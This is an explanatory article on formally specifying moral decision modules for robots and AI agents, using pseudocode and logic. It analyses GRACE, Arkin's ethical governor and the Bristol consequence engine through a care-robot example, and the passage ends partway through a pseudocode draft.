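# Formally Specifying a Moral Decision Module: Pseudocode, Deontic Logic and the Gap to Implementation

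## What a moral decision module is and what it means to specify one

A moral decision module is the component of an artificial agent that judges the agent's possible actions by moral norms and marks each one as permitted, forbidden or required. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the study of ethical reasoning by computers. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives the example of an agent flying an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The module compares an empty field, a public road and a field with people in it. Other designs are for road vehicles, household robots and therapy chatbots.

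Specifying such a module means stating precisely what it must do, separately from the code that does it. Developers can write the specification in prose, pseudocode or formal logic. The choice matters because nobody can prove a claim that two readers interpret differently.

### The module in the agent's loop

Textbook descriptions of an artificial agent use a loop: the agent perceives its surroundings, decides and acts, then perceives again. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, write the loop as two equations. Let o_t be what the agent observes at time t, b_t its internal state (memory, beliefs, the conversation so far) and a_t its action. Then

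b_t = u(b_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t = π(b_t)

The function u updates the internal state with the new observation, and the function π, called the policy, picks an action. In an agent without a moral module, anything the designers did about right and wrong is mixed into π with everything they did to make the agent effective. Jahn and colleagues call this the "flattening problem". Because one function determines both which action best serves the goal and which actions are acceptable, nobody can test or contest the second judgment separately. In their architecture, GRACE, a separate moral module determines which types of action are permissible, another component chooses the most effective action of those types, and a guard enforces the result.

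A module can also sit later in the loop. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) places the module between the policy and the actuators, the motors or other parts that carry out an action. The module receives the policy's proposed action and changes it as little as possible while lowering a penalty for broken norms.

*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* (Dennis) defines an ethical reasoner as a function that takes a description of the situation, an "ethical encoding" (such as a set of rules or utilities) and the available actions, and returns the actions that it allows or recommends. This definition covers many such designs. It is useful because it makes the encoding an input, so a hospital could replace the rules and keep the mechanism that applies them, and a reviewer could find fault with either one alone.

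### Acting according to ethics and acting from it

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, ranks four kinds of ethical agent. The lowest is the ethical impact agent, whose actions merely have ethical consequences, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Next is the implicit ethical agent, whose designers built ethical considerations into it, like a cash machine made to hand out the right amount of money. An explicit ethical agent holds general principles, applies them to varied situations and can work out a resolution when they conflict. Moor describes such an agent as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommends the explicit agent as the target for research because it is interesting enough to matter and might be possible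 to build.

Moor's earlier *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) allows that an explicit ethical agent may only "act as if it had" general principles, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) object that Moor's test requires inspecting the agent's internal logic, which regulators often cannot do when systems are complex and opaque. They propose an external test, under which an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate that expectation. An agent counts as explicit if some theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory, but nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an action the theory counts as ethical.

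The two tests classify real designs differently. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues count a vehicle fitted with Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a module that blocks a weapon system's unlawful actions, as an implicit agent. Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, call their own governor-style module for road vehicles explicit because it contains its ethical guidelines in explicit form. On the outside test, proving that a module always obeys its norms would move it out of the explicit class. This is awkward for anyone who wants explicit principles because they make proof possible. Moor's test is more useful for writing a specification because it depends on whether the norms exist in a form that somebody can read and check. The objection still applies to learned systems that contain no norms in such a form, and to questions of legal liability, the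 main concern of those who raised it.

A moral decision module does not need to be conscious. Moor compares the explicit agent to a chess program, which is not conscious but plays good chess because it receives adequate information and processes it well. Some authors call the module an artificial or mechanical conscience, but the term refers to its function of regulating actions by norms and does not imply that it has experiences. Batzorig and colleagues define "mechanical guilt" as a running total of norm violations in which later violations can count for less.

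### A care robot with three norms

The following example is an invention, small enough to carry through several notations. A care robot brings a patient medicine at set times. When the patient refuses a dose, the robot can wait, remind the patient or notify a nurse. Three norms apply:

- **N1.** The robot must not disclose health information without consent.
- **N2.** The robot must notify the nurse if a refused dose risks serious harm.
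- **N3.** Any disclosure must contain only the minimum needed.

N2 outranks N1. Jahn and colleagues build their paper around a similar tension, in which an AI therapist has to keep its patients' confidences and also recognise when it must disclose them.

A nurse would understand these norms at once. A programmer who tried to turn them into code would have to stop and ask:

- What counts as serious harm? Missing a vitamin tablet does not, missing a blood thinner may, and many drugs lie in between.
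- How likely must the harm be before a refused dose "risks" it?
- What should the robot do when it does not know the risk, say because the drug is missing from its database?
- Who consents? The patient may have dementia, and a relative may hold the legal authority. Does a form from the day of admission cover a refusal months later?
- When has the patient refused? Saying no is a refusal. Falling asleep with the tablet on the tray may not be.
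- Is a call to the nurse a disclosure at all, if the nurse already has the patient's file?
- How soon must the call follow the refusal?
- The minimum needed for what: to bring the nurse to the room, or to let the nurse judge whether to run?
- Does N3 still bind when N2 has overridden N1? Presumably it does, but nothing above states it.
- May the robot remind the patient and notify the nurse at the same time?

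Human carers fill such gaps with judgement, and rules written for humans depend on that judgement. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) observe in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout a highway code would still leave an ambiguous set of specifications. For example, drivers owe others "reasonable care", and how that phrase is interpreted depends on social norms that may change.

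### Pseudocode, logic and decision procedures

Pseudocode is the first step away from prose. O'Reilly's *Pseudocode for Pros* describes it as an informal, English-like notation for how a program will work. It fixes the order of the steps, which can decide a case. Suppose one version of the care robot first checks whether the refused dose risks serious harm and, if so, notifies the nurse. Another version first checks whether the patient has consented to disclosure and, if not, rules out notification. Both versions contain the same checks, but when a patient is in serious danger and has not consented, the first robot notifies the nurse and the second does not. The order of the lines now shows a reviewer that N2 outranks N1, but "serious" is no more precisely defined than it was in prose.

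A logic fixes what its statements mean and what follows from them. *A Survey of Static Formal Methods for Building Dependable Industrial Automation Systems* (2021) calls a method formal only if it has a precise syntax, the rules for what counts as a statement, and a precise semantics, the rules for what a statement means. A method is informal if different observers can interpret the same text differently. The survey's example of a halfway case is UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. The diagrams have a formal structure, but the terms inside them may mean different things to different readers. Most pseudocode is also halfway between formal and informal.

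N1 might be written in logic as *disclose → consent*, where the arrow means "if … then". If the patient has not consented, it follows that the robot does not disclose. It also follows that the robot does not notify the nurse, but only if the specification includes the statement *notify → disclose*. Whether a call to the nurse is a disclosure was easy to overlook in the prose, but in the logic it depends on whether somebody writes that extra line. If the line is included, N1 and N2 conflict when an endangered patient has not consented, and standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, turns the conflict into a contradiction. Finding such conflicts early is one of the method's main attractions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists, among the uses of formal methods, checking before a system is built that it can meet all its requirements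 at the same time.

A decision procedure is an algorithm that is guaranteed to answer every yes-or-no question of a given kind correctly. In ethics, the phrase is also used more loosely for any method of settling what to do. Propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", has a simple procedure for deciding whether a formula is valid, which is to check whether it holds under every combination of true and false. Four statements such as *refused*, *serious*, *consent* and *disclose* give sixteen combinations, and each further statement doubles the number. First-order logic adds expressions such as "for every patient" and "there is a drug", and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it has no decision procedure for validity.

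A specification can have a precise meaning without a machine being able to work out its consequences, and even when a machine can, the computation required varies. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) notes that reasoning requires more computation as the formal language becomes more expressive. In a running agent this matters morally as well as technically, because if a care robot's reasoner never returns an answer, the effect is the same as if the robot had decided to wait.

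### What there is to check

Sogokon and colleagues take a specification to be a description of what a system should do. The implementation is the code, sensors, learned models and hardware that produce the behaviour. Properties come between the two. A property is a single claim about all possible runs of the module, definite enough that someone could prove or refute it. A run is one complete history of what happens over time.

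Claims about runs need a way to talk about time, and temporal logic supplies two symbols for it. The box □ means "always": □(*distance to the obstacle is at least one metre*) is true of a run if the vehicle never comes closer than that. The diamond ◇ means "eventually": ◇(*the robot is at the window*) is true if the robot gets there at some point, however late. Sogokon and colleagues single out a very common combination, in which every event of one kind leads eventually to an event of another kind. N2 has this shape. With ∧ for "and", it reads:

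□((*refused* ∧ *serious*) → ◇*notify*)

The formula means that at every moment, if the patient has refused a dose and the refusal risks serious harm, the robot notifies the nurse then or later. It shows that the prose version of N2 lacks a deadline, because a call the following week would satisfy it. Some temporal logics attach a time limit to the diamond, so that ◇ with the subscript [0,10] means "within ten minutes" if the unit is the minute, but someone still has to choose the limit.

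Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification, while validation means showing that the specification describes what people wanted. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm, who summarized verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

An ethical module can pass the first test while the second remains unresolved. Dennis and Fisher report a module that ranked a robot's candidate tasks by Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics. They had a program search every combination of rankings for two or three tasks. This proved, for instance, that whenever the module chose a task that broke the third law, which requires a robot to protect itself, every alternative broke the first or the second. As they point out, this did not validate the choice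 of laws. A search over rankings cannot show whether the people around the robot would want it to follow them.

Dennis and Fisher doubt that it is enough for the people affected to read and approve the rules, as is commonly suggested, because they made a mistake with such rules themselves. They gave a smart home a well-known ethical principle and a short list of plausible facts about lights, fire and safety, and found that the house would not evacuate its occupants from a fire in the dark. They had not fully understood what the principle ruled out, and they suspect that many readers of the rules would have missed it too.

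Outside ethics, the same kind of gap has killed people. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a survey of software failures, covers the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which 346 people died. According to the survey, the flight-control software performed as designed. The design relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave falsely high readings, the software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

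It is unsettled whose wishes the specification should express. Charisi and colleagues name designers, users and regulators as three groups with an interest in the result. They say it is unclear where the ethical requirements should come from, and they find no single clear method for representing those requirements to the machine and to the people concerned. For the care robot, the hospital, the nurse and the patient may each define "serious" differently, and the formula for N2 does not specify which definition to use. If the robot's drug table marks no drug as serious, the formula is true in every run, and the robot never has to call anyone.

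## Fixing the module's place in the agent, its inputs and its outputs

A specification of a moral decision module should start with the module's signature, which lists its inputs and outputs and the type of each. Dennis's definition of an ethical reasoner is a starting point, but it doesn't specify what produces the list of available actions, whether the module may add to that list, or whether the rest of the agent must obey the module's answer. Much of this depends on where the module sits in the agent's loop.

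### Three placements

A module can be a filter after the planner. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes one such filter, Arkin's governor for weapon systems, which intercepts commands from the system's planning software. If a command involves lethal force, the governor collects evidence about the situation in logical form and tests it against a list of prohibitions and obligations. It vetoes any command that breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet.

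A filter is attractive because its designers need to know very little about the planner. They can verify the filter alone and attach it to a planner that somebody else wrote or trained. However, the filter can assess only the options that the planner proposes. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory encountered this problem with their consequence engine, which simulates the outcome of each option and compares the results. Their first version divided the robot's surroundings into a grid and evaluated every possible move. A later version, on humanoid robots, could evaluate only a few options, which the ordinary controller generated. Dennis and Fisher point out that this controller was therefore already using ethical considerations implicitly. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, also built a consequence engine outside the agent because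 it was quick to prototype, but they would have preferred to make it a component of the agent.

A module can instead run before the planner and give it the permitted kinds of action. GRACE works this way, and so does its forerunner in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), where a "deontic filter" restricts the agent's options to the permissible ones. The advantage is that the planner can look for the best plan within those limits.

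Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, shows that a planner can fail when it is trained without the moral filter that later restricts it. A simulated delivery robot had to cross a river by one of two bridges, and a person stood permanently on the shorter one. The robot learned its route by trial and error without the filter, and it learned to take the shorter bridge. When Dargasz switched the filter on, the robot kept trying to step onto that bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 test runs. A robot trained with the same filter on took the other bridge and delivered every time.

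The remaining option is to spread ethical reasoning through every decision. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) argues that a robot's ethical principles concern what happens over time, so it expresses values in temporal logic and combines them with the agent's desires when choosing a plan. Other designs add moral rewards to the rewards for completing the task. Such an agent can plan around its norms from the start and pursue moral goals of its own, but the flattening problem returns.

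The module's authority depends on which of its verdicts are binding, as well as on its place in the agent. *NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) puts a reasoning layer before action selection and lets it exclude actions that break ethical principles. The selection layer then picks the remaining action with the lowest "global expected free energy", roughly the uncertainty that all the affected parties can expect. In the paper's worked example, an agent shares out water in a drought, and the selection layer may prefer an allocation that conflicts with short-term obligations, so only the exclusions bind it. A signature that lists only "permitted" and "obligatory" as outputs omits this difference, so it should also state which verdicts are binding.

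### Why a veto cannot start a rescue

A pure filter returns a subset of P, the set of actions that the planner proposes. If P contains no rescue, the filter cannot return one, however good its norms are. Dennis and Fisher call the missing ability proactivity, which an ethical layer has if it can suggest a course of action as well as reject one.

Dargasz explains why a filter cannot enforce some duties by rejecting every other action until the planner proposes the required one. The explanation uses the standard distinction between safety and liveness properties. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as the robot never pushing anyone off the bridge. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, and any finite history can still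 continue in a way that satisfies it. Suppose a person has fallen into the water and cannot climb out but is in no danger of drowning. The duty to pull the person out at some point is a liveness property. The robot can put off the rescue at every step without ever reaching a step that violates the duty, so a filter that looks for violations has nothing to block.

Adding a deadline changes the kind of property, because "the robot rescues the person within ten steps" fails at a definite moment. A filter could then block any action that would make the deadline impossible to meet, but it would need a route to the person and so would have to do much of the rescue planning itself.

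Dargasz therefore treats the duty not to push people as a constraint, which a filter enforces while the robot continues its delivery, and the duty to rescue as a goal. When the duty to rescue applies, a separate policy trained only for rescues takes control. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), the agent instead edits its own task list during execution. If it discovers a victim near its route, it can add a second rescue to the one its user assigned.

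A veto also needs a fallback. Doing nothing is often a reasonable one for a weapon, but not for an aircraft that has to make an emergency landing, which comes down whether or not the module has approved a site. For the care robot, waiting breaks N2 whenever missing the refused dose risks serious harm. The module should therefore judge waiting as one of the possible actions, under the same norms as the rest.

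### GRACE, step by step

GRACE replaces the single policy π with three functions. Jahn and colleagues connect them as follows:

Φ_perm = MM(o_t)

a_prop = DMM(Φ_perm, o_t)

a_t = Guard(a_prop, Φ_perm, o_t)

In GRACE, the moral module (MM) first returns Φ_perm, the set of permitted kinds of action. The decision-making module (DMM), which contains the original agent and may use a neural network for it, then proposes a specific action, a_prop. If the guard rejects a_prop, the DMM has to make another proposal. Each function also keeps its own internal state.

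The moral module and the guard use different descriptions of the same behaviour. A primitive action is something the agent can execute directly, such as dialling a number. A macro action is a course of events in which primitive actions alternate with the states of the world they lead to. A macro action type is a yes-or-no test on such courses of events, for example "reports the risk of harm". Norms are mostly about these types. Jahn and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the same movement is at once moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder.

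The care robot's call to the nurse likewise falls under both "notify the nurse" and "disclose health information". If the module's input described the call only as "dial extension 12", no norm would apply and the module would detect no conflict. Somebody has to specify when a primitive action counts as an action of a given type. Jahn and colleagues write this relation as a ⊨_s φ, meaning that action a, in state s, accords with type φ. They concede that this is hard to decide when outcomes are uncertain. When the robot dials, for example, the call may go unanswered.

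Their running example is a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with two rules:

- **δ1.** If a piece of information is privacy-sensitive, protect it.
- **δ2.** If the patient expresses an explicit wish, follow it.

Rule δ2 outranks δ1. Both are defaults in the sense of the philosopher John Horty's default logic, so each holds unless a stronger rule defeats it.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message reveals the patient's location, which is sensitive, so δ1 applies. It contains no request, so δ2 does not apply. The moral module returns one permitted type, protecting the location. An effective emergency call would have to disclose the location, so the decision-making module has no useful action available and idles. The guard confirms that idling protects the location and allows it, so no one calls for help even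 though every component has met its specification.

GRACE's remedy is a fourth party, the moral advisor, which may be a human overseer, a committee or a body of rules. If the advisor sees no violation it returns nothing. Otherwise it returns the action taken, the type of action it expected and the reason. Here it reports that the assistant idled when it should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module first works out which component was at fault. Reporting was not among the permitted types, so the fault lies in its own rules, and it adds a new one:

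- **δ3.** If a risk of harm is foreseeable, report it.

The new rule gets priority over every rule that applied in the criticised case. Only δ1 did, so δ3 now outranks δ1.

In Case 4, the patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. All three rules apply. The module settles the conflict between reporting and privacy because δ3 outranks δ1. Reporting also conflicts with following the patient's wish, but the order does not rank δ3 against δ2. The module therefore returns both types of action as permitted, although the assistant cannot do both, and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. Jahn and colleagues present this as a case where that module's flexibility is useful, since it can estimate how real the danger is and whether an intervention would succeed. In their version, it decides to report because this best fits its therapeutic goal. The guard then checks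 the call and might reject it if, for instance, the number is not an emergency number.

An assistant tuned to keep its patients' trust might follow the patient's wish instead of reporting, and the guard would allow that too. GRACE is meant to keep moral questions separate from instrumental ones, but here it leaves a moral question about a person's life to the instrumental component. This gap arises because the patient had expressed no wish in the first conversation, so the advisor's correction did not rank δ3 against δ2. The gap may also persist, because if the assistant happens to report, the advisor sees no violation and returns nothing, leaving the two rules unranked for the next patient.

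A reviewer can use the written interface to find this gap before it affects any patient. The reviewer checks the combinations of rules that may apply together for a permitted set containing two mutually exclusive types.

### What the prototypes have tested

Jahn and colleagues worked through the therapy cases on paper. They cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and one for language models, but give no measurements for the second.

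Dargasz's thesis contains results for the reinforcement-learning design. In the main test, the delivery robot shared a simulated bridge with one person while another walked along the shore and could fall in. A hand-written program acted as the advisor and taught the robot to put the duty to rescue people above the duty not to push them. Over 1,000 episodes, the robot always made its delivery. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot rescued them every time. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, as the ranking required, matching the 44 episodes in which it detected a conflict between the two duties. The test is good evidence that the robot followed its rules in a small grid world, but it doesn't show whether the ranking is desirable.

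The robot and its advisor had the same norm but applied it differently. The advisor's program counted stepping onto an occupied bridge as a breach of the duty not to push. The robot's training had penalised only actual pushes, so it walked onto the bridge and stopped short of the person. Similarly, the advisor expected the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it rescued whoever was nearest. The advisor kept sending corrections, but the robot already had the rule and ignored them. The two differed in how they linked the type of action to primitive steps, and feedback about rules cannot fix that.

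When Jahn and colleagues published GRACE in conference proceedings in July 2026, they were still developing a full implementation. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces the agent's performance, how reliably the agent keeps to its norms, and how well it takes advice from real human overseers. Writing the action types in temporal logic and generating the guard automatically from those formulas are also future work.

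### A checklist for the interface

The module's output must show whether the action types it returns are alternatives or joint duties, and a plain set cannot show this. GRACE's guard accepts any action that satisfies at least one permitted type. This is right in Case 4, where the two types are alternatives. But suppose the care robot's module returns "notify the nurse" and "disclose only the minimum". A call in which the robot reads out the patient's entire file satisfies the first type, so the guard accepts it and N3 has no effect. Dargasz's design avoids the problem by choosing one consistent set of duties and allowing only actions that satisfy all of them.

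An empty set is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that no norm applies or that every action is forbidden. If a patient only says good morning, none of the therapy assistant's rules applies and Φ_perm is empty. Taken literally, the guard's condition would then reject every reply, because none satisfies a permitted type, even though no norm forbids any of them. The module needs a different output value for each meaning.

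The forbidden case can arise even when no two norms conflict. Dargasz defines a conflict as two obligations that no single action satisfies. Suppose one rule forbids the care robot from reminding a patient who has asked for peace, another forbids notifying anyone without consent, and a third forbids waiting when there is a risk. Any two of these rules leave one action open, but all three together leave none, so a designer who checks only pairs of rules will miss the problem.

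Missing data is easy to overlook because demonstrations usually supply all the inputs. Arkin's group assumed that the system could identify targets accurately, and their case studies provided the information in advance. Lerma and Peñaloza represent a belief by three numbers that add up to one, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which distinguishes "unknown" from "probably false". How the module then uses the uncertainty is a moral choice. In their drought example, uncertain data may lower a community's ethical priority, so the place with the worst sensors could get less water.

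When options tie, GRACE leaves the choice to the instrumental component, while Dargasz's robot picks at random so that it does not freeze. A designer can also send the case to a person, if there is time. Dennis and Fisher note that the time available ranges from fractions of a second for a system that prevents collisions to perhaps minutes for one that advises a committee. They propose separating the components that gather evidence from the one that judges it, so that each can have its own time limit.

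The table applies the checklist to the care robot. The answers are one possible set, and the hospital would have to approve them.

| Question for any interface | Care robot |
|---|---|
| What are the types of the inputs? | Refusal: yes, no or unclear. Harm: none, minor, serious or unknown. Consent: given, withheld or unknown. Each candidate action lists its recipient and the information it conveys. |
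| What is the type of the output, and does it bind? | A list of alternatives, each a set of duties that the robot must meet together. The verdict is binding. |
| Can the module add an action? | Yes. It can add a call to the nurse that the planner did not propose. |
| What happens when data is missing? | If the drug is not in the database, harm is "unknown", and the robot treats it as serious. |
| What if no norm applies? | The module returns "unrestricted", and the planner chooses freely. |
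| What if the norms exclude every action? | The module returns "none permitted", and the robot asks the nurse to come to the room without giving a reason. |
| Who settles a tie? | N2 outranks N1. The nurse on duty decides between unranked duties, and the robot records the case. |
| What are the deadlines? | The module answers within two seconds, or the robot acts as if no action were permitted. A call under N2 follows within ten minutes of the refusal. |

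## Writing the decision procedure as pseudocode

A module's signature specifies its inputs and outputs but not the steps between them. If those steps are written in pseudocode, a reader can trace a case line by line and work out what the robot would do. Arkin's ethical governor and the Bristol consequence engine are both short enough to read this way, and both have gaps that a careful reader can find without running any code.

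### Arkin's governor: prohibitions first, then obligations

The governor stores each norm as a record. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012), the record contains the norm's type (prohibition or obligation), its origin (the laws of war or the rules for a mission), its status (active or inactive), a short and a full description in English, a class for sorting, and a logical formula. For example, the formula for the prohibition on attacking cultural property is true when the robot has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. A prohibition's formula describes the violation, so it must be false before the robot may act. The governor uses the English descriptions only to show the operator which norm caused a veto, not to make the decision.

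Slightly simplified, the procedure that applies the records is:

```
WHILE the robot has authority to use force, military necessity
      exists and a person has taken responsibility
    IF the target's identity is certain enough
        IF every active prohibition is false
            IF at least one active obligation is true
                look for a proportionate way to use force
                IF one exists: use it
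                ELSE: hold fire, continue the mission
            ELSE: hold fire, continue the mission
        ELSE
            IF the target has surrendered or is wounded
                ask friendly forces to take a prisoner
            ELSE: hold fire, report, replan, continue the mission
    report status
```

Let f₁ … f_m be the active prohibitions and o₁ … o_n the active obligations. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the two middle tests amount to

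(¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬f_m) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ o_n)

The governor therefore blocks any attack that no obligation requires, even if no prohibition forbids it. This default is sensible for a weapon, since a robot should not kill people merely because nothing forbids it, but it would be bad for the care robot. None of the three norms requires the care robot to remind a patient about a dose, so under this procedure it would never remind anyone.

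If someone deactivates every obligation, the right-hand part of the formula is false and the robot never fires. If someone deactivates every prohibition, the left-hand part is true, and only the proportionality test can stop an attack that an obligation requires. Mistakes in the list of prohibitions are therefore more dangerous than mistakes in the list of obligations. The original design requires "two-key" permission before anyone changes the stored laws of war.

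Arkin and colleagues use the word "satisfied" differently for the two lists. The prohibitions are satisfied when all their formulas are false, and the obligations when at least one is true. An obligation's formula describes a situation that calls for force, such as the presence of a convoy that the orders require the robot to attack. If the formula is true, the duty applies, but the robot may not have fulfilled it. When two duties apply at once, the procedure does not check that the proposed act fulfils both.

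The outermost IF has no ELSE. When the target's identity is too uncertain, the procedure skips to the status report without allowing or forbidding the attack. The article's prose fills this gap by making such a target ineligible for attack and adding that the robot could try to reduce the uncertainty. A programmer who had only the pseudocode would have to guess, and one who let through every proposal the governor hadn't blocked would allow this attack.

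The test for surrender is also oddly placed, because the procedure reaches it only after some prohibition is found to be true. If nobody has written a prohibition on attacking people who have surrendered, or if its record is inactive, the test never runs.

In the 2009 version of the algorithm, after the tests, the robot optimises proportionality, which means keeping civilian harm within what the military aim justifies, and then attacks. This version also has no branch for cases where no proportionate option exists, although the accompanying prose and a separate subroutine cover them. The 2012 version adds that branch but still has none for uncertain identification.

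It is also unclear which logic the governor uses. A diagram of the design labels the component that applies the norms "Deontic Logic". But Arkin and colleagues write that first-order logic is enough, because the requirements and prohibitions in the laws of war are fairly clear, and that deontic logic would suit healthcare better. The 2009 prototype evaluates plain propositional formulas. Its "prohibition" and "obligation" labels only determine which list a record belongs to, so the program cannot infer that two norms conflict. If a prohibition and an obligation both apply, it stops at the prohibition without testing the obligation.

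Arkin's group ran the prototype in simulation with a controller that proposed attacking every enemy it had identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the landmark prohibition blocked the attack. In the other, a convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed an attack that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi, because the target's assumed priority permitted limited civilian harm. Both runs matched the pseudocode, but the robot had confidently identified the target each time, so neither tested what happens at the missing ELSE.

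*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, by Shim and Arkin, adapts the governor for people with Parkinson's disease. The robot attends sessions between a patient and a caregiver and intervenes when someone's dignity or safety is at risk. A veto was not enough for this, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules and added a field for the response that a broken rule triggers. The six rules cover yelling, foul language, interrupting, long silence, leaving the seat and danger. One of the "obligations", to stay until the session ends, applies to the patient, not the robot. When several rules fire, the robot follows a priority order based on expert advice, with safety first, and picks at random between rules of equal rank.

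The robot also keeps a short history and stops using any response that has failed to end the problem. This is a fault in the case of danger, where the robot's only responses are one spoken warning, a turn of the head and a stopping gesture. If these fail and the danger continues, the robot has no warnings left for the highest-ranked situation.

### The consequence engine: scoring what would happen

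Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, start from outcomes instead of a list of norms. For each action it simulates, their engine scores the danger to the robot and to the human separately. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into a hole. In paraphrase, the rule for choosing is:

```
IF the human is equally safe whatever the robot does
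    RETURN the actions that are safe for the robot
ELSE
    RETURN the actions with the lowest danger score for the human
```

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has three options. The scores for the robot and the human come from the article, and the last column is their sum.

| Action | Robot | Human | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
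| Go ahead and right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The human's scores are 10, 10 and 4. They differ, so the ELSE branch applies and returns the action that scores 4. The robot bumps into the person and keeps them out of the hole. If the person had already turned back, the scores would all be 0 and the robot would look after its own safety. It would do the same if the person were too far away to reach, because the scores would then all be 10, and "equally safe" includes the case where the person falls whatever the robot does.

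The rule never adds the two scores together, but Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, describes the chosen action as having "the lowest combined outcome values". The prose instruction "Choose the least dangerous action" describes both methods equally well. They pick the same action with these numbers, but would disagree if a collision scored 6 instead of 4. The rule would still send the robot into the person's path, because 6 is less than 10. The sum for that action would be 12, so a robot that added the scores would stand still and let the person fall.

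The ELSE branch also leaves out the danger to the robot. If two actions score 4 for the human and one destroys the robot, the rule returns both. The later version in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* avoids this by comparing the human's scores first and then the robot's.

A single wrong word can reverse such a rule. The magazine Create Digital reprinted the rule with "not all" in the first line instead of "for all". In the example, the human's scores differ, so the misprinted rule returns the actions that are safe for the robot, and the robot stands still while the person falls. When the human is equally safe in every case, the misprinted rule returns every action, including the one that takes the robot into the hole. Tracing one example reveals the error. Such a change can also be deliberate. Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* describes how changing one line of code could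 make Winfield's robot, which pointed people to the correct one of two buttons, competitive or aggressive instead.

### Why the robot sometimes saved nobody

The Bristol group tested the engine on small wheeled robots. Other robots played the humans, and the hole was a virtual square in the arena. The engine simulated about 30 actions, looking ten seconds ahead, and started again from scratch every half second. With one "human" heading for the hole, the robot diverted it every time. According to Winfield's 2014 blog post on the trials, when two "humans" started at equal distances from the hole, the robot saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In those 14 runs, it had time to save one.

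The rule is part of the cause because it refers to "the human", in the singular. With two people in danger, one rescue gives them scores of 4 and 10 and the other gives 10 and 4, so "lowest" does not pick out either action. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left this tie unresolved because they thought the choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. But the tie alone does not make a rescue fail, since a robot that picked either person arbitrarily and kept going would have had time to save that person.

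Noise explains the successes better than the failures. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other and the robot set off without facing a dilemma.

Winfield attributes the failures to "dithering". In the videos the robot starts towards one person, then almost immediately detects the other and changes course. This can happen because the engine makes a new decision every half second and keeps no record of its previous choices. In one run the robot had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds and had missed its chance by 10.5 seconds. The engine ran about nine times in between. A tie rule alone might not have helped. If the robot had tossed a coin each time, the chance of all nine tosses favouring the same person would have been 1 in 256.

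The procedure lacks a line such as "if a rescue is under way and can still succeed, continue it". The robot should still update its predictions, because the simulation assumes that people keep walking in a straight line, and the frequent restarts correct the resulting errors.

This diagnosis is plausible but not proven. The robots ran a different version of the printed rule, which gave each action a weighted sum of scores, including closeness to the goal and danger to each party, and chose the action with the best total. Winfield and colleagues also did not repeat the trial with only a tie rule or only a memory added, which would have separated the two causes. The videos are the best evidence available, and they suggest repeated decisions about an unresolved tie.

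Even a better procedure could not guarantee a rescue. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that no device can always choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuous quantity such as distance. Suppose a robot reaches one person from some starting positions and the other person from others. If its position at the deadline varies continuously with its starting position, from some starting positions it will still be between the two when time runs out. Adding "if undecided, go left" does not solve the problem, because the robot then has to decide whether it is undecided. Random noise makes such a failure hard to arrange deliberately, but it can still happen by accident. Lamport adds that good design can make the probability of failure negligible, so 14 failures in 33 runs is far more than the principle requires, even in an experiment balanced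 on purpose.

### Pseudocode for the care robot

A first draft for the care robot might look like this. Braces enclose duties that the robot must meet together, and "or" separates alternatives.

```
1  WHILE refusal = unclear
2      remind the patient
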